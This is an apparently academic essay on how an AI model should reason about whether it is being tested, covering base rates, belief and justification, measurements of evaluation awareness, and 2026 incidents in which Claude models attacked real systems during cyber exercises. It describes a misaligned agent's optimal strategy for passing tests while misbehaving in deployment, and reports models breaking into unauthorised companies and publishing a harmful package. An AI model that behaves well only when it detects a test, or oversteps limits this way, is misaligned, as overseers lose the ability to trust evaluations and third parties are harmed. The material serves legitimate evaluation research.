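The best reply to the objection about uncertainty depends on how the company decides which runs are tests. Suppose it makes a random draw before each run, with a 0.9 chance of a test. The model's credence that it is being tested should then be 0.9, however it divides its credence among the runs it might be in, provided it treats the draw as irrelevant to which run it is in. This 0.9 is much more like a probability in roulette, because the model doesn't have to assume that it is equally likely to be in each run. If an employee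 drew up the schedule for reasons unknown to the model, the model does need an indifference principle.

A very wide range of credences can also prevent a model from learning. If the model's odds of being in a test could be any positive number, they could still be any positive number after a clue that multiplies them by 100, so the model could never learn about its situation from such clues. A narrower range avoids this problem, but the model needs some reason to exclude the extremes, and the known proportion of tests seems to be the best reason available.

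### Which runs to count

The figure of 0.9 comes from counting only runs that open with the deletion request. Suppose a model handles 10 million runs in a day, of which 10,000 are tests. Suppose 5,000 of the day's runs ask it to break into a computer network, and 4,900 of those are tests. Tests then make up 0.001 of all runs but 0.98 of the runs with that request.

A reference class is the collection from which one takes a frequency. In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak holds that a person's credence may match the frequency in a class if they have no evidence about a narrower or competing class. *Are You a Sim?*, a reply to Bostrom, similarly argues that someone with particular information about whether they have a property should rely on that information, not on how common the property is in general. The model has information about the task it was given, so it should use 0.98.

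The model would reach the same figure by starting from all 10 million runs and applying Bayes's rule. The prior odds are 999 to 1 against a test. The request appears in 49 percent of tests and in about one in 100,000 real runs, which brings the odds to 49 to 1 in favour of a test. A model that uses all its information therefore gets the same answer whether it starts from a broad class or a narrow one.

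Base rates are harder to use when a request belongs to two classes with different rates. Suppose the model knows that 98 percent of requests to break into a network are tests, but that only 1 percent of the runs involving a certain hospital are. It then receives a request to break into the hospital's network. The two rates don't determine the share of tests among such requests, which could be almost anything. The model could look for further evidence, such as how often the hospital hires people to test its security. Without any, a range of credences seems more honest than a single number.

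A model may also have no good way to learn these rates. Its training data may describe how developers tested earlier models, but it can't include records of how people will use this one. A developer could state the rate in the model's instructions, but the model would need some reason to trust the statement, just as it would with the register. Past runs would be a useful sample only if the model remembered them and found out afterwards which were tests.

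In a similar problem from Elga, Dr. Evil remembers building hundreds of brains in vats whose experiences match his own. An anonymous referee objected that if Dr. Evil trusts this memory, he should also trust that he is the builder and not one of the brains. Elga replies that someone with this memory can trust it about what happened to Dr. Evil without trusting that he is Dr. Evil. Similarly, the model can trust the register about how many runs are tests while doubting a line in its instructions that describes the current run as real. But if the model suspects that someone invented the register, it is unsure which possible world it is in, and Elga's principle doesn't apply to that question.

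### Runs, steps and copies

Even within one reference class, the model has to decide what to count. Suppose each of the 900 tests lasts ten steps and each of the 100 real runs lasts ninety. Tests then make up 90 percent of the runs but only half of the 18,000 steps. On Elga's principle, the model should count the moments it can't distinguish from its own. Each run has one opening request, so at that point its credence that it is being tested should be 0.9. If it can see its earlier steps and knows how long tests last, it can be certain at step eleven that the run is real. A credence of one half is right only if it can't tell which step it has reached, for example because the software has deleted the earlier conversation.

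The same problem arises when tests are repeated. Suppose evaluators wrote 45 test tasks and ran each 20 times, while the model also received 100 real tasks, each run once. Tests make up only 31 percent of the distinct tasks but 900 of the 1,000 runs. Under Elga's principle, the model must count every run, so the base rate is again 0.9.

Counting becomes controversial when the number of runs is unknown. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers", following David Lewis, answer one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders", following Elga, answer one third,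 because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

The company could create the same problem for its model. Suppose it tosses a fair coin once. On heads it runs the model on one real request, and on tails it runs nine tests. A thirder counts the possible runs, weighted by the chance that each occurs, and gives "test" a credence of 0.9. A halfer gives it 0.5, because heads and tails were equally likely. Elga's indifference principle doesn't settle the dispute, since the two outcomes belong to different possible worlds. The dispute doesn't arise in the original example, because all 1,000 runs take place and the model knows how many are tests.

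Thirders and halfers may still agree about what to do. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, note that each way of forming beliefs fits the best advance plan if the agent pairs it with the right way of evaluating choices. Suppose the model can make a bet in each run that pays 1 dollar in a test and loses *y* dollars in a real run. A thirder who counts only the current run's payoff expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1*y* dollars. A halfer who assumes that all nine copies would make the same choice expects to gain 0.5 × 9 − 0.5*y* dollars. Although their credences differ widely, both accept the bet when *y* is below 9 and refuse it when *y* is above 9.

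### When the tester sets the base rate

In the model that Chen and colleagues analyse, a tester must decide whether to deploy an AI agent whose goals may conflict with the tester's. The agent first goes through *N* tests, which the tester deliberately makes look exactly like the real task, and it keeps no memory from one to the next. It knows these rules but not which stage it has reached. In each test, and again if it is deployed, it chooses between a good action that the tester wants and a bad one. A misaligned agent gains *R* by taking the bad action in deployment, loses 1 by taking the good action there, and gets 0 if the tester never deploys it. Its actions in tests affect its payoff only by influencing whether the tester deploys it.

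Suppose the tester deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in every test. Because the agent can't tell the stages apart, it must take the good action with the same probability *p* in all of them. A misaligned agent's expected payoff is therefore

*p*^N × ((1 − *p*)*R* − *p*).

The first factor is the probability that the agent passes every test, and the second is its average payoff in deployment. Their product is highest when the agent behaves well with probability *p* = (*N* / (*N* + 1)) × (*R* / (*R* + 1)). If *R* is 1 and there are nine tests, *p* is 0.45, and the agent passes them all less than once in a thousand attempts. More tests make the agent behave well slightly more often, but they also give the tester more chances to catch it. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger.

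An aligned agent takes the good action every time and is always deployed, so nine of its ten stages are tests and its credence that it is being tested should be 0.9. A misaligned agent seldom reaches deployment, so its credence should be above 0.9999. It still takes the bad action more than half the time, because its payoff depends entirely on the rare stage that is real. Being nearly certain of a test therefore doesn't make it rational to ignore the possibility of deployment.

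Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will expose almost every misaligned agent even if the agent receives partial clues about whether it is being tested, as long as each possible clue has at least some fixed minimum probability of appearing in a test. Choosing the number of tests at random can also create doubt without erasing the agent's memories, but only if the tester can commit to the plan in advance. Without that commitment, the tests are useless because the agent can work out which stage would be the last.

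Staging more tests makes any given run more likely to be a test, so the agent is right to become more confident that it is being tested. This reasoning has an odd result in Elga's Dr. Evil case. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with his experiences and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". Similarly, a company could raise its model's credence that it is being tested from 0.9 to 0.999 by repeating its tests, without changing the real runs.

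For the agents that Chen and colleagues describe, this does no harm. The aligned agent takes the good action whether or not the task is real, and the misaligned one cares only about real tasks. The maintenance model may resemble neither. If it protects data it takes to be real but treats test data as disposable, every additional test gives it more reason to delete the records, so more testing could make it more dangerous.

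### Why 0.999 may not be enough for belief

A model with a credence of 0.9 that it is being tested has not yet settled the question. On a simple view, it may believe a claim outright once the claim's probability passes some threshold, such as 0.99. The model then could not justifiably believe "this is a test" in the original example, but it could if 999 of the 1,000 runs were tests.

The lottery paradox is a well-known difficulty for the threshold view. Suppose a model knows that one of 1,000 runs is real and the rest are tests. Its credence that any given run is a test is 0.999, so on the threshold view it may believe this of each one. If it may also believe whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, it may believe that all 1,000 runs are tests, which contradicts its knowledge that one is real. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer schedule produces the same result.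 Some defenders of thresholds accept all the individual beliefs and deny that the model may combine them.

Buchak's argument against thresholds applies even to a single belief. In one of her cases, a blue bus hits someone's car at night, and the only evidence about who owns the bus is that the Blue Bus Company operates 80 percent of the city's blue buses. In another, two companies each operate half of the green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75 percent of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. The probability is higher in the first case, but it seems reasonable to form a belief about the owner only in the second. Similarly, if someone stole your phone while only Jake and Barbara were in the room, statistics about men and theft might give you a high credence that Jake took it, but he could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular.

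A person can become more confident that something is true while ceasing to believe it outright. Buchak describes Kelly, a game-show contestant who believes she will lose because the person choosing the winner hates her. Her credence that she will lose is 0.95. She then learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she no longer believes that she will lose, only that she almost certainly will. Buchak concludes that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, though she allows that statistics alone might sometimes justify belief.

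One explanation of the difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not hold it if it were false. Buchak observes that if Jake is guilty and looks guilty, he might not have looked guilty had he been innocent, but he would still have been a man. When test and deployment inputs are indistinguishable, a model's belief that it is being tested can't be sensitive if it rests on the base rate, because the model would have formed the same belief in deployment. But sensitivity is too demanding a requirement for justified belief in general. If you were a brain in a vat, you would still believe that you weren't, yet most philosophers think you are justified in believing that you aren't one.

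Martin Smith distinguishes evidence that justifies a belief from evidence that only makes it likely by whether an error would need explaining. In *What Else Justification Could Be*, he compares this to the difference between a law that holds other things being equal and a mere statistical regularity. According to *Justification knowledge and normality* (2020), the evidence must give the claim normic support, which means that the claim is true in the most normal situations in which the evidence is true. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would call for an explanation, so what is normal need not be frequent. If you seem to see a red wall and there isn't one, something must have gone wrong with your eyes or the lighting, but a winning lottery ticket needs no such explanation, because some ticket had to win. Smith also points out that any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses is extraordinarily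 unlikely but would need no special explanation, so you aren't justified in believing beforehand that it won't occur.

A real run among 999 tests is like the winning ticket in a lottery. The schedule includes one real run, and nothing has to go wrong for the model to be in it. The schedule therefore gives no normic support to "this is a test", even at a probability of 0.999. Now suppose the software is designed to show a banner only in tests, but a fault makes it appear in some real runs too, so that only 95 percent of the runs with a banner are tests. A banner in a real run would call for an explanation, so on Smith's view a model that sees the banner could be justified in believing "this is a test" at a credence of 0.95.

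Background information can also provide normic support when the input provides none. If the developers have not yet released the model, a real request would mean that someone had leaked it or connected it to a live system by mistake. The model could then be justified in believing that it was being tested, even if real requests would look the same. Normic support might also explain why a model that has never heard of tests may take a request at face value, since impersonation usually calls for an explanation. Once the model learns that evaluators routinely imitate employees, it has such an explanation, and a staged request is less clearly abnormal.

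Smith's view has drawbacks. He avoids the lottery paradox by denying that we may believe of each ticket that it will lose, so he can keep the principle that justified beliefs can be combined. Suppose the model sees the banner in 100 runs and the faults are independent. If the model may believe of each run that it is a test, it may also believe that all 100 are tests, although the probability of this is about 0.6 percent. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* gives a counterexample to Smith's account of legal evidence and argues that normic support doesn't explain our reluctance to reach verdicts on bare statistics. Even if Smith's explanation fails, Buchak's cases count against a simple threshold.

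### What the model may assert

Suppose the model has good evidence that 900 of the 1,000 runs are tests, and a user asks whether it is being tested. An evidentialist can let it answer that the chance is about nine in ten. Evidentialism alone doesn't determine whether stronger odds would permit a flat "yes". An evidentialist who accepts a threshold of 0.99 could allow that answer at 0.999, but one who agrees with Smith or Buchak would still require the model to state the odds.

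A reliabilist can also allow a model that has never seen a register to say "nine in ten", if training has given it well-calibrated credences. If 999 runs in 1,000 were tests, a reliabilist who judges reliability across all runs could also allow the model to say flatly that it is being tested, but one who judges it only across real runs would not.

Many philosophers hold that we should assert only what we know. Under that rule and the safety condition, the model may report the figures in the register, if it knows them, and the odds they support. It may not say "this is a test", even in the 900 runs where that is true. Buchak mentions Igor Douven's more permissive rule, which lets speakers assert whatever is rationally credible to them. But if bare statistics can't make outright belief rational, saying "this is a test" breaks that rule too.

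On Weatherson's position, if the model doesn't know how the company chose which runs to stage, it may accept that 900 of the runs are tests, but it need not accept any exact probability that its own run is one. If it also has no trustworthy information about the proportion of tests, an evidentialist would allow it to conclude only that it can't tell.

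## How well models can tell tests from real use

A model has to rely on base rates alone only when its input is equally likely in a test and in real use. Many tests contain clues that they are tests, such as the layout of an exam question. Measurements of how well models use these clues vary with the kind of test and with whether researchers ask the model if it is being tested, read what it writes unprompted, or examine its activations.

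### Sorting transcripts

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models whether each one came from an evaluation. According to *EvalDetectBench*, which builds on this work, the highest AUROC among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

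The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a set of scores separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Perfect sorting gives 1. If the inputs are indistinguishable, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so either transcript is equally likely to score higher and the AUROC is 0.5. A model with an AUROC of 0.83 ranks about one pair in six wrongly. The share of tests in the collection doesn't affect the measure.

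*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. The transcripts therefore contained clues that the models missed.

*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, and a model's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the transcripts were different.

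Asking a model about testing may itself make it suspicious. If this raises the scores of all transcripts equally, the AUROC doesn't change, because the transcripts stay in the same order. But if it mainly raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC will be misleading. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which neither study checked.

A larger problem is that judges' scores depend on which model wrote the transcript. Six models each judged real coding sessions produced by all six. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more like real use, these sessions scored on average 0.155 lower than the others. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although all the sessions were real. A judge's measured ability to recognise tests therefore depends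 partly on which models' conversations are in the sample of real use. Having the judge rewrite up to nine of the last messages in each conversation did not remove the effect.

To correct for this, *EvalDetectBench* groups the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agentic sessions. It standardises the scores within each group, rescales them to match the judge's scores for its own family, and then combines the adjusted and original scores, weighted 10 percent and 90 percent. For six models, this moved the AUROC closer to the result from using only transcripts by the judge's own family. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction. A model judging its own run should be less likely to be misled this way, because its own style appears in both tests and real use.

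A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, it almost never answered that the motive was to measure a model. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually chose a benchmark. The two answers can be consistent, because a benchmark may consist of practical tasks, but the difference shows that a single answer is weak evidence of whether a model believes it is being tested.

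### False alarms in real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares established tests with actual ChatGPT traffic, using three measures of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the first, separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and classified it as a test or real use. For the second, an automated monitor looked for places where the model doing the task reasoned, unprompted, that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The third measure was "metagaming", or reasoning about how others would oversee or grade the work.

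| Measure | Established tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Unprompted reasoning about an alignment evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that these tests were easy to tell apart from real use. The classifiers relied mainly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

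Real conversations sometimes have the same features. Many of the false alarms came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. The homework cases are clear mistakes, but the others are less clear, because a user who gives the model a puzzle to see how well it does is also running a small test, even though the conversation counts as production traffic.

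The effect of a 5.38 percent false alarm rate depends on the base rate of tests. Suppose GPT-5.2 classified the 10 million runs in the earlier example, of which 10,000 are tests, with the error rates in the table. It would correctly flag at least 9,890 tests, but it would also flag about 537,000 real runs, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged runs would be tests. If 900 of 1,000 runs were tests, more than 99 percent of the flagged runs would be tests.

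These error rates may not apply to the maintenance model. The real conversations came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and did not include any from business accounts, coding agents or software that calls the model directly. So the researchers did not measure the 5.38 percent figure on inputs like a request to delete records on a server.

### Tests that copy real use

The same OpenAI researchers also built tests that are much harder to recognise. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. If the conversation is copied exactly, the new model receives the same words as the model that originally answered. The researchers sampled the conversations at random from ordinary traffic, so each input is also about as likely in the test as in deployment. For text-only conversations, these tests come close to strict indistinguishability.

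On all three measures, the rates for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Even if a "test" verdict were 2.6 times as common in a simulated conversation as in a real one, it would raise a credence of 0.9 that a conversation is simulated only to about 0.96. For established tests, the corresponding factor was about 18.

Real use is harder to simulate when a model uses tools, because the tools' results depend on files and services that may have changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an attempt based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which another language model supplied the tool results. GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. In the simplest version, it chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then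 gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. With these additions, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the 50 percent expected from guessing. A different judge or a longer session might still reveal differences.

Many safety tests concern situations that have not yet occurred, so researchers can't copy them from real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one language model generates a scenario and simulates everyone and everything the tested model encounters. They showed the tested model a generated transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the generated transcript only 2 percent of the time,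 and GPT-5.5 chose it 1 percent of the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the inventing model revise each step after criticism from a copy of the tested model. The rates rose to 7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three are still far below the 50 percent expected if a model couldn't tell the transcripts apart. The revisions also made the scenarios drift away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, because making a scenario realistic often conflicts with making it test a specific behaviour.

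The comparison somewhat exaggerates how easily a model could recognise such a test while taking it, because the model would see only one situation, with no real example beside it. The real transcripts in the main comparison were also ordinary chats, so their subject matter alone may have been enough to distinguish them from the tests. Still, developers seem able to closely imitate everyday requests, but not yet the unusual, high-stakes situations that concern them most.

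### What models volunteer and what their activations contain

Ahlqvist and colleagues treat a model's unprompted remarks about testing as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness. They think its success at telling test transcripts from real-use ones when asked is probably closer to an upper bound.

How often a model identifies tests when asked and how often it mentions them spontaneously can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0 percent to 2.3 percent. Counting only spontaneous mentions would have made the newer model seem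 less aware of tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models did, so the decline isn't a general trend.

It is also unclear how much a model's remark that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Donnelly and colleagues discuss other work, which finds that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. A remark that makes no difference to behaviour is weaker evidence of a belief than one that changes the model's plans.

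Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its activations, without asking the model. Heidari and colleagues used a linear probe, which scores activations by how far they lie along a chosen direction. They found the direction by comparing a model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the same direction separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark.

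The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, though it fell to chance or below at some other layers. A separate language model read the outputs and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs. For four of the six models, the probe's scores predicted such signs no better than a randomly chosen direction did. But when the researchers pushed activations along the probe's direction towards the evaluator side, several models wrote more about testing.

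Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, 16 percent of the translations showed signs of evaluation awareness, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. These signs were much more common in tests, but most translations from the tests showed none.

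A probe's result is hard to verify because researchers don't usually know whether a model recognised a prompt as a test. To get a better indication, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. When told that it wasn't being evaluated, the model used the sign on less than 1 percent of prompts, which suggests that the sign tracks whether the model thinks it is being tested.

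The model mostly responded to exam-like features. It added the sign to 99.7 percent of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but to 5 percent of its answers to a well-known set of harmful requests. It also added the sign in 14.8 percent of sampled conversations with real users. As in the OpenAI study, some of these users may have been testing the model.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations with three kinds of tools. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each tool had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72, and on one set, none did clearly better than chance. A negative probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. The experiment covers only one model, and training a model to produce a sign may change how it represents tests.

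### How far a clue should move a credence

Suppose a server with no activity before the run is a clue that the run is a test. Such a server appears in 80 percent of tests, and in 20 percent of real runs because some real servers are new. The clue's likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so finding it multiplies the odds of a test by 4. If the model checks and finds earlier activity, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, and the odds fall to a quarter of what they were.

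| Credence in a test beforehand | Clue present | Clue absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.97 | about 0.69 |
| 0.001 | about 0.004 | about 0.00025 |

Counting the runs in the first row gives the same results. The clue appears in 720 of the 900 tests and 20 of the 100 real runs, so the probability that a run with the clue is a test is 720/740, or about 0.97. The clue is missing from 180 tests and 80 real runs, so the probability that a run without it is a test is 180/260, or about 0.69. A clue that makes one model nearly certain it is being tested should still leave a model with a low enough base rate of tests nearly certain that its run is real, so a model also needs a base rate that it has good reason to accept.

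Several clues together can overcome a low base rate. Five independent clues of this strength would raise the credence from 0.001 to just above one half, because together they multiply the odds by 4^5, or 1,024. But clues are often connected. If new servers also tend to have few files, finding few files on a server already known to be new adds little evidence.

An AUROC doesn't measure how much a particular clue should change a credence. Suppose the inactive server appears in 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real runs, and a model gives every run with it the same high score and every other run the same low score. If we pick one test and one real run at random, only the test has the clue 64 percent of the time. The two scores tie 32 percent of the time, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. A banner that appears in 60 percent of tests and in no real runs also gives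 an AUROC of 0.8. Seeing the banner would prove that the run was a test, but not seeing it would lower a credence of 0.9 in being tested only to 0.78.

If the clue is instead a confirmation that evaluators can't forge, and it appears in 60 percent of real runs and in no tests, the AUROC is again 0.8. But this clue can prove only that a run is real. A model may need only one flaw in the imitation to recognise a test, but to recognise real use it needs a feature that an evaluator could not, or probably would not, have imitated. It may therefore get better at spotting flaws without getting better at recognising real use.

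### What the measurements imply for justification

These studies provide the track record a reliabilist needs to judge whether a model's beliefs are justified. GPT-5.2's rate of correct answers was at least 0.989 on established tests and about 0.946 on ordinary conversations. The two rates add up to more than 1.93, whereas they could add up to at most 1 if the inputs were indistinguishable. Its way of classifying transcripts was therefore reliable in both settings, so a reliabilist could count its beliefs of either kind as justified without first deciding which setting has priority.

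When nearly all runs are real, a process can be right about 95 percent of the time even if its "test" verdicts are nearly always wrong. This raises the generality problem, because we must choose whether to assess the whole process or only the part that leads to "test". Assessing only that part is more informative here, since a belief that a run is a test gains little support from the many times the model correctly classified a run as real.

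A reliabilist also has to measure the process that produced the belief. GPT-5.2's classifiers read complete transcripts because researchers asked them to, while a working model may have seen only the first message and may never consider whether it is being tested. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, unprompted, explicit reasoning about an alignment evaluation was between 67 and 1,489 times as common in alignment tests as in real conversations. Models don't reach this conclusion in most tests, but when they do, it is much stronger evidence than a "test" verdict given on request. If one run in a thousand were an alignment test of this kind, the conclusion would be true between 6 and 60 percent of the time.

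For an evidentialist, a clue that the model can detect means that the tested copy and the deployed copy no longer share all their evidence. A copy that finds a new server may be justified in a higher credence that it is being tested than a copy that finds years of activity. The evidentialist usually doesn't need to decide whether the model's internal signal is also evidence, because whatever triggered the signal, such as an exam-style layout, can be treated as the evidence instead. Before the model writes anything, the signal depends only on its weights and its input, so it can't contain information about the run that they lack.

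The model must also be able to recognize what that layout means. A model that correctly identifies a test when asked can presumably do this, even if it never raises the subject. It has support for a high credence, and so has propositional justification, but it may lack the corresponding doxastic justification because it may not have used that support. If the model can't identify a test even when asked, and only a probe can extract the distinction, it is more like Feldman and Conee's logic student, who knew a sentence but couldn't see what followed from it.

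The remaining difficult case is a model that is inclined to answer "test" but can't say why. On its own, such an inclination resembles the clairvoyant's belief about the President. But if published measurements gave the model good reason to accept that its "test" verdicts were about 18 times as common in tests as in real use, it could treat the inclination as evidence with that likelihood ratio, much as someone can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. The ratio would have to come from runs like its own, so the maintenance model could not use a figure based on exams and ordinary chats to decide how far to trust its suspicions about a live server.

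The knowledge-first view sets a higher standard. In the example of the inactive server, 20 of the 740 runs with the clue are real, so a model that concludes outright "this is a test" could easily have been wrong. Under the safety condition, it doesn't know that it is being tested, even though its credence should be 0.97. It could know this if it recognised something that almost never appears in real use, such as the exact wording of an unpublished test question. An exam-style layout isn't enough, because students also paste in their homework.

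Simulated conversations make it harder for a deployed model to know that its run is real. When developers replay an ordinary chat, the user's message is genuine, but nobody is waiting for the new reply. A deployed model's only basis for concluding that someone is waiting is that replays are rare, and the safety condition doesn't specify how rare they would have to be.

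## Models that took real systems for a simulation in 2026

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during four capture-the-flag security exercises, in which a model has to get into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this was false because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the exercises, and neither company knew that the machines were online. The instructions also put no limits on where the models could look.

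A model that believed it was being tested in these runs was right. Its mistake was to believe that every system it touched was simulated, as is usually the case in a test. Whether it was allowed to attack a system is a separate question, because a real company can agree to take part in an exercise. Once the models had left the mock networks, they were still being tested, but the systems they reached were real and they did not have permission to attack them.

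### What each model concluded

| Model | Conclusion about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Continued until the session timed out |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company | Stopped after recognising the company |

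Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. Anthropic later cut the transcript off at various points and inserted questions, as if interrupting the run. The model answered that the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 percent of the time. Asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it assigned an average of 47 percent to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27 percent to a system built for the exercise, and 25 percent to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company is too high for the model to assume it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model answered every time that it had none.

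Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It decided to publish a harmful software package in a public registry and noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then convinced itself not to worry. Fifteen outside systems, most likely security companies' automatic scanners, installed the package, and the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

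The research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and, unlike Mythos 5, systematically tested whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated company's system, believing the system belonged to another competitor's exercise. Much later, it recognised a real company's name and stopped. Its stopping was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, though it might have stopped later.

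In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, but usually described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. It had already tried to abandon the task, but a software fault prevented it. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

### From a reasonable mistake to biased reasoning

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic judged that its instructions and the faulty setup had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It noted that security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) was harsher, faulting the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. It also withdrew Anthropic's strong claims about what the models believed, which had been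 based on what the models wrote.

The main evidence of bias comes from comparing how Mythos 5 interpreted its tools' outputs during the run with how separate copies of it judged each output without the rest of the run. Anthropic asked the copies whether each output was evidence of a real or a simulated system, and they judged 79 percent to be evidence of a real one. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated only three outputs, about 1 percent, as evidence of a real system. It described 72 percent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 percent. For the research model, in the period when it was testing its surroundings, the share judged to be evidence of a real system was 66 percent in isolation and 31 percent during the run.

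These gaps probably overstate the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model was working on a task. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction that there was no internet access. Someone with strong prior evidence of a simulation can recognise that an output is evidence of a real system and still reasonably conclude that the system is simulated.

But prior evidence of this kind has a limit. Suppose the instructions give a model a credence of 0.98 that it is in an ordinary practice network, 0.01 that it is in a replica of the whole internet, and 0.01 that someone has connected it to the real internet by mistake, so its credence that everything is simulated is 0.99. It then sees a series of outputs that the replica and the real internet would certainly produce, but an ordinary practice network would produce only once in 10,000 times. The outputs all but rule out the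 practice network and leave the other two possibilities equally likely, so the credence that everything is simulated falls to about one half. It falls even though none of the outputs favoured the real internet over the replica, because the instructions had mainly supported the practice network.

Other results are hard to explain by prior evidence. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though signs that the internet was real had been accumulating. It then jumped to about 40 percent after the software condensed the conversation into a summary for the second time. The summary contained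 no new evidence about the outside world, so the model's answers seem to have depended on how much of its earlier reasoning remained in its context.

The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Whether a server is real doesn't depend on whether operators read the answer. Anthropic considers this effect small, and the word "private" may have encouraged admissions.

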